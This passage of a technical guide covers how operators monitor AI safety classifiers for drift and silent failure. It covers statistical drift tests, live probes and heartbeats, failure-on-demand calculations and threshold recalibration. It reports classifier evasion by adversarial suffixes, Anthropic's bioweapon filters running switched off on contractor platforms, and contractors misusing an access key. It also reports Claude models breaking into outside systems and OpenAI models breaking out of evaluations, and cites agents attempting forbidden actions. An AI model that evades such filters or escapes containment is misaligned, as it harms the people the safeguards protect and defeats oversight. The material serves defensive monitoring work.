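| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
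| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Detecting Singlish prompts from Llama Guard's scores took more than three times as long as detecting suffixes, while suffixes took the longest to detect from DeBERTa's scores. An alarm level or expected delay that suits one classifier may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

The false-alarm rates of 2% to 9.5% are for quiet streams of only 500 prompts. The running example has 2,000 times that many prompts a day, so the same rates would mean between 40 and 190 false alarms daily. An operator with that much traffic should run the monitor on a random sample of it, and set the alarm level using quiet streams that last as long as the operator wants to go without a false alarm.

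Leong states that the experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference was harmless and most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores. The long texts also show that alarms can have little to do with accuracy. The software cut each text after 1,000 characters, which removed the whole harmful passage from 200 of the 300, but the monitor still raised alarms in response to the harmless text that remained.

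A further test shows the opposite problem. Leong took 22 prompts with suffixes that had successfully fooled DeBERTa and fed them to the monitor. DeBERTa gave most of them scores of about 0.01, the same as harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. So the monitor was good at noticing harmful prompts that the classifier recognised and nearly useless for those that it didn't. (Llama Guard scored most of the same prompts as harmful, which is the idea behind a comparison classifier, a subject for the next section.)

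### Small changes and mixed traffic

In Leong's main experiment, all the traffic changed at once. When only part of it changed, the KS monitor needed about 20% of prompts to be of the new kind before it detected the change in at least 80% of streams. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, needed only 4%. In its usual form, it adds up small deviations instead of looking at one window at a time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

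z_t is how far the latest score lies above the reference average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for normal variation, which Leong set at 0.5. S keeps falling back towards zero while scores stay near the reference average, but a small, lasting rise in scores pushes it up until it crosses the alarm level. At 4%, which is still 400 times the base rate in the running example, the alarm took about 930 prompts. These figures come from a simulation in which Leong drew the new scores from a bell curve instead of measuring them, so real traffic could give different results.

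Real harmless traffic is also more varied than the prompts Leong first used to set the alarm level. When he tested a mixture of general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating the alarm level on a representative mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the same mixture rose to 100% in one run but stayed near 6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results. An operator who wants CUSUM's sensitivity should therefore first try it on a few weeks of their own traffic.

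### Looking at the texts as well as the scores

Two very different texts can get the same score, so a score monitor may miss a new kind of traffic altogether. A kernel test compares the texts' embeddings instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The constant σ sets what counts as far. The test then computes

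MMD² = (average k within the window) + (average k within the reference) − 2 × (average k between window and reference).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if both groups come from the same kind of traffic, because texts are then as similar across the groups as within them. If the window contains something new, similarity across the groups falls and the MMD rises. To find the alarm level, Leong pooled reference embeddings, split them at random 1,000 times, and took the MMD value that only 5% of the splits exceeded.

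The kernel test detected the change at the first opportunity in all 120 streams tested. But the windows used to test detection contained only new prompts, so its speed isn't comparable with the KS monitor's. It also raised false alarms on up to 10% of quiet windows, depending on the classifier. Its main drawback for an operator is that it responds to any change of subject, so a news event or a new school term could set it off without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

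### A test that can run without an end date

An alarm level set on quiet streams holds only for streams of about the same length. A betting test gives a guarantee for any length of time. It keeps a running total, called wealth, which starts at 1 and changes with each observation:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(T_t − μ₀)).

T_t is the new observation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and μ₀ is its average when nothing has changed. W is the wealth of a gambler who bets that observations will be higher than μ₀, and λ_t is the stake. If nothing has changed, the gambler has no reason to expect a profit, so a large W is evidence of a change. The alarm goes off when W reaches 1/α. Without a change, the chance that this ever happens is at most α, however long the test runs and however often someone looks at it. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier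 Certificates* (2026) applies to control systems.

Leong applied the test to unlabelled scores, but it also works with labels. Suppose specialists write one new violating exchange every day for the classifier in the running example, and T is 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 otherwise. With μ₀ at 0.05 and a stake of 3, every catch multiplies the wealth by 0.85 and every miss multiplies it by 3.85. Three misses in the first nine days would bring the wealth to 21.5, above the alarm level of 20 for α = 5%. If recall had fallen to 80%, the alarm would come after about 25 days on average.

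The guarantee requires that the observations have fixed limits, that the gambler choose each stake before seeing the result, and that μ₀ be the true average. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the operator has only an estimate of μ₀ from an earlier sample. In Leong's simulations of 500-step streams, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when μ₀ was exact and up to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related method whose guarantee holds only with high probability because it also relies on a calibration sample.

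The operator can avoid this problem by testing against the required accuracy instead of the old accuracy. With μ₀ at 0.10, the guarantee covers every recall of 90% or more, so the operator doesn't need to know the exact starting point. But the test is slower. If recall fell to 80%, the alarm would take about 75 items on average, so the specialists would have to write three a day to get it within a month. As in any other test, these items also need to resemble what real users send.

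The betting test is also slower than the simpler KS monitor. On unlabelled scores, it detected the change in all 120 of Leong's streams after an average of 35.7 prompts, compared with 27.5 for the KS monitor when it had the same reference scores. However, the betting test gives the operator control over false alarms during months of continuous use.

### Adding labels from a model

Monitors that use no labels can estimate error rates only if the classifier's confidence is well calibrated on current traffic, and drift may have changed that calibration. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by combining many labels from a model with a few from people. Suppose a language model reviews all 1,095 of a day's blocks and labels 93% of them wrongful. People then review 100 of those blocks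 and find 90 wrongful, where the model had labelled 94 of the same 100 wrongful. The corrected estimate is 93% + (90% − 94%) = 89%. On average, the correction removes the model's bias even if the model is poor, but a poor model leaves a wider margin of error.

The alarm goes off when a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. Because the average covers the whole period, the alarm is slow to detect late drift. If the miss rate rose by 15 percentage points after six stable months and the tolerance were 5 points, the true average would take another three months to cross the limit. Restarting the average after each re-test would shorten the delay.

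Monitoring each topic separately also matters. Li simulated a mild fall in a model's answer quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even when a strong model labelled 30% of the answers, whereas separate monitors could with the same number of labels. But using separate monitors increases the overall risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups in the running example, the wealth in each would have to reach 400 instead of 20 to keep that risk at 5%, which takes about twice as many items.

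### Estimating errors from the classifier's internal state

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to measure a safety classifier's accuracy more directly. They train small models to estimate, from the classifier's internal activations, the probability that its decision is wrong. One estimator covers exchanges the classifier passed, where any error is missed harm, and another covers exchanges it blocked, where any error is over-blocking. If the first estimator is well calibrated, its average over all passed exchanges equals the share that are actually violations.

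The monitor counts the decisions with an estimated chance of being correct below 50% and, separately, those with a chance below 95%. It accumulates evidence much as CUSUM does, and raises an alarm when either count stays above its normal rate for long enough.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, that they had left out of the estimators' training. After 2,000 items of normal traffic, the share of items from one new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They ran each of these campaigns ten times. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and at the median alarm 11.5% of incoming items belonged to the campaign. Every alarm came from the estimator for passed exchanges, as it should have, because these campaigns mostly produced missed harm. In two further campaigns, built from harmless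 items that the classifier wrongly blocked, every alarm came from the other estimator.

The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 quiet streams. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores raised none and detected the same 100 campaigns at a median rate of 0.134, so the first monitor was only slightly more sensitive. A better reason to use it is that an alarm indicates which kind of error has probably increased. A third monitor, which counted low-confidence decisions, was useless at the same setting. It raised false alarms on all 90 quiet streams because the share of such decisions rose from 6.1% in the calibration traffic to just 7.3% in later quiet traffic.

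The operator needs access to the classifier's internal state, which customers of a commercial service rarely have. Scores alone are a weak substitute, since a classifier often passes harmful exchanges with high confidence. On this traffic, estimators that used the internal state identified 35% of the harm that Llama Guard had missed, compared with 10% for estimators that used only its score. The operator also needs examples labelled under its own policy. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to label theirs, and its labels matched human ones 93% of the time.

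In the running example, an attack rate of 11.5% would mean about 130,000 campaign exchanges a day on top of the usual million, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor could detect a campaign of a few dozen. The monitor also misses any change that leaves its counts the same, and the estimators can lose their calibration as traffic drifts. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row and added each one to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic, two later campaigns raised no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any of the items, so nobody could confirm whether those campaigns had done damage.

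### Complaints and appeals

User appeals are another signal of drift. Suppose that, in the example, 2% of wrongly blocked users appeal, which is about 20 appeals a day. If the classifier's false-positive rate doubled, there would be about 40, and the operator would probably notice on the first day. Appeals also show who is affected. If many come from nurses asking about drug doses, for example, the operator can add harmless questions of that kind to the next re-test.

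Appeals don't reveal misses, because a user who got forbidden help has every reason to keep quiet, and other people rarely see the exchange. If outsiders reported 1% of misses, the operator would get one report every 20 days at a recall of 95% and one every five days at 80%. Reports are more likely when the output reaches a victim, as a harassing message does, or when the operator pays researchers for jailbreaks. Each report deserves investigation, but a lack of reports is not evidence that recall has stayed the same.

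This imbalance can lead a team to move a threshold the wrong way. If the operator moved from the current threshold to the higher one in the first section's table, wrongful blocks would fall from 1,000 to 500 a day and appeals would halve. Misses would rise from 5 to 12, but almost nobody would complain about them. A team that judged its filter by complaints would see only an improvement and might raise the threshold again.

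Appeals are an unreliable measure of wrongful blocks. Their number depends on how easy it is to appeal, and some users appeal correct blocks. Many others reword the request or leave instead of appealing, and those who get an answer through a fallback may not know they were blocked. The operator should track appeals per block, have people review them, and treat a rise as a reason to estimate the false-positive rate from a random sample of blocks.

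### After an alarm

An alarm means something measurable has changed, but accuracy may not have fallen. Leong recommends using alarms to prompt human review rather than to trigger automatic enforcement.

The operator should therefore run a labelled re-test before adjusting anything. Suppose an influx of harmless creative writing raises the scores in the running example, and an engineer mistakes it for an attack and switches to the lower threshold. The classifier would then wrongly block about 2,000 more exchanges a day to catch two more violations. The engineer would also have lost the chance to get an as-found result.

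It helps to save the exchanges that set off the alarm and check whether anyone released an update that day. A small test can then show whether the problem is urgent. If six or more misses on 50 fresh violating items count as a failure, the test would detect a fall in recall to 80% about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm less than 4% of the time if recall were still 95%. It would detect a fall to 90% only 38% of the time, so a good result doesn't replace the full re-test, which should include traffic from the time of the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu, for example, had 300 items from the same mixture of traffic labelled before they considered any repair.

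If a language model supplies the labels, the operator should also check that the model hasn't changed. In Li's method, the current labelling model, or judge, regularly labels a fixed set of items that also have human labels. Because the items stay the same, any lasting change in the results must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, this check identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the main alarm, the check was right in 110 of 120 runs.

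If either error rate is past its action limit, the operator can use the as-found figures to choose a repair. If both are within their limits, the operator can leave the classifier as it is and take a new reference sample from the changed traffic. The new reference makes the monitor less sensitive to further changes of the same kind, as in Sandoval and Topcu's consecutive campaigns, so the next scheduled re-test should go ahead even if the monitor raises no alarm.

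## Verifying safety mechanisms that rarely act

Re-tests and monitors can reveal that a busy classifier has become less accurate. They reveal much less about a standby mechanism, which may go for months without blocking anything. An operator of an AI system may rely on several of these:

| Mechanism | When it acts | How it could fail unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for a rare catastrophic harm | An exchange concerns, for example, a biological weapon | One product bypasses it |
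| Account-level trigger | One customer keeps sending flagged requests | The counter resets too early |
| Fallback route | A classifier flags a request, and the software sends it to a less capable model | The request goes to the original model anyway |
| Human escalation | A classifier refers a case to staff | Cases collect in a queue that nobody opens |
| Shutdown switch | Staff have to stop a model at once | The switch doesn't cover recently added servers |
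| Output filter behind an input filter | A violating reply gets past the input filter and the model | Replies no longer reach the filter |

OpenAI describes an account-level trigger in its guidance for developers. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. A customer whose users behave well could use the service for years without triggering these measures.

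Anthropic has used a fallback in a similar way. The journalist Aaron Leong reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) that the company restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models after it found researchers using Claude for potentially dangerous biology.

Output filters have few answers to check when an input filter screens prompts first. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that blocks prompts with a harm score of at least 0.90 and checks an answer only if the prompt scored at least 0.30. A language model answered 774 of the study's 970 test prompts, and the output filter would have checked 79 of those answers. Providers' own filters can act even more rarely. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, they ended 10 of 13,500 runs, and eight of those ten involved the same scenario.

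A filter on busy traffic usually flags something even when no one sends harmful requests, because it makes mistakes. If a biological-weapons filter in the running example wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless exchanges, it would raise about 10 false flags a day, and a day without any flags would be a strong sign of failure. On a small route with 1,000 exchanges a day, the same filter would raise a false flag about once in 100 days, so a day without flags would be little evidence of failure.

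### Safeguards found switched off

Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

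The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the logs did not show what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed on the platforms in that period. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high-risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse.

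Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having found the dangerous conversations, because staff read only what it flagged. The company also concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Its previous Risk Report, published while the classifiers were still off, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

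The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic learned of the failure from an outside tip.

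Few other cases are public. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a related failure, of containment rather than of a filter, in which misconfigured test environments let Claude models break into the systems of three organisations. Companies may have found other disabled filters without disclosing them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic revealed much that it "did not have to disclose", and according to The Next Web, no competitor is known to have published anything comparable. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

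### The chance that a mechanism is out of action

Engineers who maintain industrial safety equipment have a standard method for choosing how often to test standby mechanisms. It differs from the method for gradual drift because a standby mechanism either works or doesn't.

Suppose a mechanism fails silently at a constant rate λ, and a test at time 0 shows that it works. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If the next test comes after an interval T, the average of this probability over the interval is

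(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

This is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the mechanism has already failed when someone needs it. The formula divides by two because a failure at a random moment goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average.

With one silent failure every two years, λ is 0.5 a year. Tests every 90 days then give a PFD of 0.5 × (90/365) / 2, or about 0.06, and tests every 30 days give about 0.02. Suppose the operator in the running example has an output filter for biological weapons, and ten dangerous replies a year reach it. The operator should expect a failed filter to let one through about every 20 months with 90-day tests, and about every five years with 30-day tests. These are in addition to the replies that a working filter misses.

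IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses the PFD to define four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers values from 0.01 to 0.1, and each further level is ten times stricter. The level a plant needs depends on how its risk without the mechanism compares with the risk it can tolerate. If the operator in the example could accept one unfiltered dangerous reply in ten years instead of ten a year, the filter would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. That requires a PFD of at most 0.01, even before counting ordinary misses, so testing every 30 days would not be enough.

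The formula also assumes instant repair. If engineers take three days to fix a failed filter and the service keeps running without it, the PFD rises by λ × 3 days, or about 0.004. The operator can avoid this increase by closing the affected route until the filter works again.

The failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody publishes failure rates for AI filters. After t years without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/t per year. Showing that a filter fails no more than once every two years would take six years without a failure. Six filters that each ran for one year without a failure would provide the same evidence only if they fail independently and at the same rate.

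### Partial tests

Testing the whole mechanism every 15 days would bring the PFD in the example down to 0.01, but full tests can be expensive or disruptive. Oil and gas plants have this problem with their emergency shutdown valves, which stay open in normal operation and have to close in an accident. A valve that hasn't moved for years may stick, but closing it completely to find out stops production.

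In a partial-stroke test, the plant closes the valve part of the way and opens it again. This shows that the valve can move and that the equipment that drives it works. It doesn't show that the valve would close completely and hold back the flow, so the plant still needs full tests, though it can run them less often. If C is the share of failures that the partial test exposes, known as its coverage, then

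PFD = (1 − C)λT_full/2 + CλT_partial/2.

For a filter, the equivalent is a daily probe. If the probe exposes 80% of failures and the operator still runs a full test every 30 days, the PFD is 0.2 × 0.0205 + 0.8 × 0.0007, or about 0.005.

Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the failures that the probe can't expose. Sending it every hour instead of every day would lower the PFD by only about 0.0005, while raising its coverage to 90% would lower it to about 0.003. If the coverage were really 50%, the PFD would be about 0.011, more than double the original estimate. To estimate coverage, the operator can list known kinds of failure and check which ones the probe would reveal:

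| Failure | Does a daily probe expose it? |
| --- | --- |
| Text on the main route no longer reaches the filter | Yes |
| A smaller product bypasses the filter | Only if a probe goes through that product |
| The filter returns no score, and the software lets the exchange pass | Only if the fault also affects the probe |
| The filter flags the exchange, but the reply goes out anyway | Only if someone checks what the user received |
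| The filter doesn't recognise a new kind of violation | No; this takes a re-test with fresh examples |

The valve test can unintentionally shut down the plant. Some plants prevent this with a device that stops the valve from closing too far, but then the valve can't do its job if an accident happens during the test. An operator who probes an AI system faces a similar choice. A realistic probe may get an account banned, but exempting test accounts may disable the mechanism the probe is meant to test.

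### Designing a live probe

If the input filter blocks a probe, the operator learns nothing about the output filter behind it. To test the output filter alone, the operator can insert a stored violating reply where the model's answer would appear. Other probes should run through the whole system, from the user's screen to the final action, because the connections between parts can fail even when each part works.

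The same applies to the model's own refusals. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how often agents attempted forbidden actions with how often those actions took effect. On more complex tasks, Llama 3.1's rate of attempted violations was 82%, but outside controls kept the rate of completed violations to 41%. Counting only completed violations would have understated the model's tendency to break the rules by half, and if the controls failed, completed violations could immediately double.

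A safety mechanism's final action may come several steps after the classifier's decision. To test OpenAI's account trigger fully, a test organisation would have to send high-risk requests for more than a week, then check that the error appeared, the email arrived and access stopped. OpenAI would have to run or approve such a test, because it warns that repeated violations can lead to a customer's whole organisation losing access. It also blocks individual users by an identifier that the customer attaches to their requests, and it currently can't reverse such a block. Customers can still test their own part of the process, such as whether a simulated warning reaches someone who knows how to handle it. For human escalation, the operator should measure how long a test case waits before a person opens it, including at night and at weekends. Operators can test a shutdown switch partially on one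 isolated server every month and fully during planned maintenance.

A probe should count as successful only if the right layer gave the right response. Providers report blocks in different ways. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, the call to OpenAI failed with a message about cybersecurity risk, while Gemini returned a reply that its filters had blocked the request. If the operator's software counts any failed call as a block, it will wrongly record every probe as successful during a network outage.

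The software that judges the outcome also needs testing. Jun Wen Leong, whose monitoring experiments appeared in the previous section, also tried hiding factual questions in conversations as a check against evasion. Fake replies passed in all 150 sessions with GPT-5.1 because his scoring program accepted almost any reply that wasn't empty or a refusal. Running the program on a few replies that should fail would expose this kind of fault.

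The operator must be able to tell probes from real traffic without the filter being able to do the same. Anthropic's internal flag shows how badly a label on special traffic can go wrong. It is safer to list the probes in a separate record, let the system treat them like any other exchange, and remove them from the statistics afterwards. If a probe triggers a ban, staff can lift it through the normal appeal process, which also tests that process.

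A fixed probe can also get special treatment by accident, for example if it leaks into the classifier's training data or the software reuses a stored result. The operator should vary the wording, language, account, product and time of day. Someone outside the team that runs the filter can also send unannounced probes from ordinary-looking accounts. If the system blocks all 40 of the usual probes but only 30 of 40 comparable unannounced ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

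Tests can leave a mechanism switched off. Evaluators sometimes weaken safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for instance, says that the models that broke out of its cybersecurity evaluations were "operating under reduced safeguards". Suppose someone forgets to restore the filter after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test. That adds 0.01 to the PFD, however short the interval between tests. This increase alone is twice the 0.005 that the daily probe achieved. Temporary settings should expire automatically. After each test, one harmful probe can confirm that the filter is on again, and one harmless request can confirm that normal service has resumed.

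### When no score arrives

A filter can be running and properly connected but still return nothing. Leong found this when he used three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the safety of prompts from 0 to 1. Reasoning models' hidden reasoning counts towards any limit on reply length, which is also why GPT-5.6 Sol returned empty replies in Jordan's tests.

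With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini returned no valid scores for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini returned valid scores for all 100 and Gemini for 99, and each model's scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The failed calls returned an empty reply with no error message. Leong's software had scored empty replies as 1.0, meaning certainly unsafe, so some models seemed to rate everything as dangerous. He first suspected the models' training. If his software had scored empty replies as safe, every harmful prompt would have passed. Leong presents this case as hypothetical and has no data on how many real systems use such tight limits.

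At less extreme token limits, harmful prompts stopped getting valid scores before harmless ones did. For o3, half of the harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with extra text meant to fool a classifier needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that more than 99% of harmless prompts would get a score, but in his tests only 13% of the harmful ones got one. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap came from their harmfulness, length or strangeness.

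A common safeguard against silent failures is a heartbeat, a signal that a component must send at regular intervals. A missing signal triggers an alarm. For a filter, a better heartbeat sends one harmful and one harmless text to the filter every minute and checks that both scores arrive and fall within the expected ranges. Confirming that the program is running isn't enough, since Leong's models were running too. A heartbeat that sent only harmless texts would have missed the problem with o3 at 80 tokens.

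The operator can also count valid scores in live traffic, which requires no labels. A million exchanges a day should produce a million scores, so a loss of even 1,000 would be obvious. But if only the day's 100 violating exchanges lost their scores, 99.99% would still be valid, which is why the heartbeat needs harmful texts. The check should also reject impossible values. Leong's records contained scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale that ended at 1, both caused by errors in reading the reply.

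A missing score needs its own rule, because it means neither safe nor unsafe. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe three possible responses for self-driving cars, which carry over fairly well:

- Fail-safe: the car stops. A chatbot would withhold the reply.
- Fail-operational: the car switches to a backup system. A chatbot would send the exchange to a second classifier.
- Fail-degraded: the car slows down and keeps a greater distance. A chatbot would use a less capable model as a fallback.

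If 0.5% of the exchanges in the running example got no score, withholding those replies would block about 5,000 users a day, five times as many as the classifier already wrongly blocks. Letting them all through would release one extra violation every two days if missing scores were unrelated to harm, and more if Leong's pattern held. For a general filter, the best choice is probably to send unscored exchanges to a second classifier and block them only if that fails too. For a narrow filter against catastrophic harms, withholding the reply is easier to justify.

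Heartbeats and missing-score rules detect only failures that someone anticipated. Yang and Wang built a monitor for a simulated car's pedestrian detector, with a rule that the detector must keep detecting nearby pedestrians with high confidence. The monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures in difficult conditions and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently identified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that.

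### A second classifier as a check

A second classifier can expose the confident errors of the first if it tends to make different mistakes. Leong tested this with 49 harmful prompts that an attack program had altered until one classifier, DeBERTa, scored them as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 and Text-Moderation flagged 46. Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa, so the second classifier may not need a different one, although four classifiers were too few to establish this.

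General-purpose language models also worked. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the 49 and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. It cost about 3 cents per 1,000 calls, or about $33 a day for the million daily exchanges in the running example. GPT-5.1 flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 6 harmless prompts, at roughly nine times the price. Both did worse in other languages. With Spanish translations, GPT-4o mini flagged only 31.

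A false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000 wrongful flags a day in the example, so the comparison classifier shouldn't block anything on its own, but it is more useful for finding misses. If it flagged 4 of the 5 violations that the main classifier misses each day, reviewers who read 1,000 of its flags a day would find about one missed violation every two days. That is slightly better than the earlier method of reviewing the passed exchanges with the highest scores, and it can also find violations that the main classifier scored low. The estimate is optimistic because Leong's prompts got past one classifier, while violations that ordinary users write may be hard for both classifiers to detect.

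A comparison classifier with its own connection to the traffic can also reveal an outage. If voice exchanges stop reaching the main filter, the comparison classifier will still flag violations in them, and the operator will see that the main filter has no record of those violations. This doesn't work if both depend on the same software to deliver the text.

Leong suggests that staff immediately investigate exchanges that the main classifier passes but the comparison classifier scores at 0.99 or above, and review those it scores between 0.5 and 0.99. He calls these thresholds rules of thumb and did not validate them. Agreement between the classifiers does not prove that an exchange is safe, since 12 of the 49 altered prompts got past both DeBERTa and Llama Guard. In a separate test with two versions of one classifier, an attacker with full access to both got safe scores from both on 6 of the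 13 prompts that the classifiers had first scored as harmful.

### Failures that aren't random

The PFD formula comes from work on equipment whose parts fail at random, at measurable rates. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such methods don't suit software, let alone machine learning. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and only a design change removes the flaw. In Khlaaf's view, estimating a random failure rate for software is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause the failures.

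On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the filters had not run since the company introduced them. λ describes failures that begin at a random moment, so no value of it fits a fault that was present from the start. One probe through those platforms on the first day would have exposed the fault, but any number of probes through other products would have missed it.

AI filters also face attackers, which breaks the formula's assumption that failures and demands are independent. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines a filter based on a harmfulness score from inside a model and finds that it mainly removed attacks that would have failed anyway. With nothing blocked, 27% of the prompts led to harmful output. When the filter blocked the half with the highest scores, 42% of the remaining prompts did. Blocking half the prompts therefore prevented only about a fifth of the harmful outputs.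 The filter was still better than random blocking that affected harmless users equally, and the study gives ordinary insensitivity as the cause of most of the successful attacks that got through. But a filter could block a test probe written as a plain harmful request every day and still miss the attacks that succeed against the model.

Multiplying the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of several layers is also unsafe, because it can understate the chance that they all fail together. If two filters each have a PFD of 0.06, fail independently, and are tested on the same day every 90 days, the chance that both are down is about 0.005, not the 0.0036 that multiplication gives. If one failure in ten disables both at once, for example through a faulty setting in shared software, the chance doubles to about 0.01. Anthropic's flag disabled both the classifiers and the logs that might have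 revealed the failure.

To claim a safety integrity level under IEC 61508, a manufacturer needs a low enough PFD and must also meet design and development requirements that address systematic faults. The operator in the example therefore can't claim level 2 for its filter just because the formula gives 0.005.

Only the part of the calculation that relates the test interval to the duration of a failure still applies. A fault that the test can detect lasts at most one interval plus the repair time, whether it arose from chance, a design flaw or an attack. If the fault begins at a time unrelated to the tests, it goes undetected for half an interval on average. Testing every 30 days instead of every 90 therefore cuts that average from 45 days to 15, whatever the failure rate.

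For an AI system, the longest possible exposure probably matters more than the average. Once someone discovers that a filter is off, the ten dangerous replies a year in the example could become hundreds in a day. A daily probe limits the exposure to about a day plus repair time, but only for faults it can detect. Repeating the same probe doesn't increase its coverage, because each repeat will miss the same systematic faults. The operator should therefore list the kinds of failure that its tests can detect on each route and how long each could last, rather than claim that the filter is available 99.5% of the time.

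## Recalibrating a threshold, with the case of Claude Fable 5

When a probe finds a disconnected filter, someone reconnects it. The right response is less obvious when a re-test shows an error rate past its action limit, because several repairs could bring that rate back and most would also change the other one. This order of work reduces the risk of making things worse:

1. Record the as-found result before anyone changes anything.
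2. Find the cause.
3. Choose the smallest repair that is sufficient.
4. Check the repair on data that nobody used to make it.
5. Do a shadow run on live traffic.
6. Release the new version with a way back to the old one.
7. Record the as-left result.

### Finding the smallest repair

| What the operator finds | Smallest repair likely to be sufficient |
| --- | --- |
| Some exchanges bypass the classifier or reach it cut short | Fix the software and leave the threshold alone |
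| All scores have moved up or down, but violations still rank above harmless exchanges | Move the threshold |
| The same, and other parts of the system also use the scores | Refit the score calibration |
| The classifier no longer ranks some violations above harmless exchanges | Retrain the classifier |
| Reviewers disagree about what the classifier should block | Rewrite the policy, relabel the examples and usually retrain |

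To refit the calibration, engineers fit a function such as σ(as + b) to recent labelled examples, where s is the old score, so that the corrected scores match real frequencies again. If a is positive, the ranking stays the same, so for a single threshold, moving the threshold works just as well. Refitting is worth doing when the same scores are also used in a cascade, a drift monitor and the sampling of live traffic, because one correction then fixes them all.

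Moving a threshold can hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose the voice product in the running example, which handles 2% of all exchanges, bypasses the classifier, so overall recall falls from 95% to about 93%. An engineer who doesn't look for the cause could switch to the lower threshold in the first section's table. Overall recall would return to 95%, but the system would wrongly block about 2,000 more exchanges a day, and the voice product would still have no filter.

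If the fault is in the model's own refusals, correcting it with a new system prompt or further training could also change refusals on unrelated topics, so the check afterwards should cover all topics.

### Moving a threshold step by step

Suppose an update to the model that feeds the example's classifier has raised all the scores slightly. In the re-test, the classifier wrongly blocks 30 of 15,000 harmless items, or 0.2%, which is above the action limit of 0.14%. It misses 12 of 400 violating items, a recall of 97%. Higher scores would increase both the false-positive rate and recall, so the operator decides to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is back to 0.1%.

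The operator takes a random sample of 50,000 harmless exchanges from recent traffic, scores them with the updated system and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. A target rate of 0.1% allows 50 blocks, so the new threshold is the 50th-highest score, which might be 0.62 instead of 0.50. For N harmless exchanges and a target rate F, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k = F × N.

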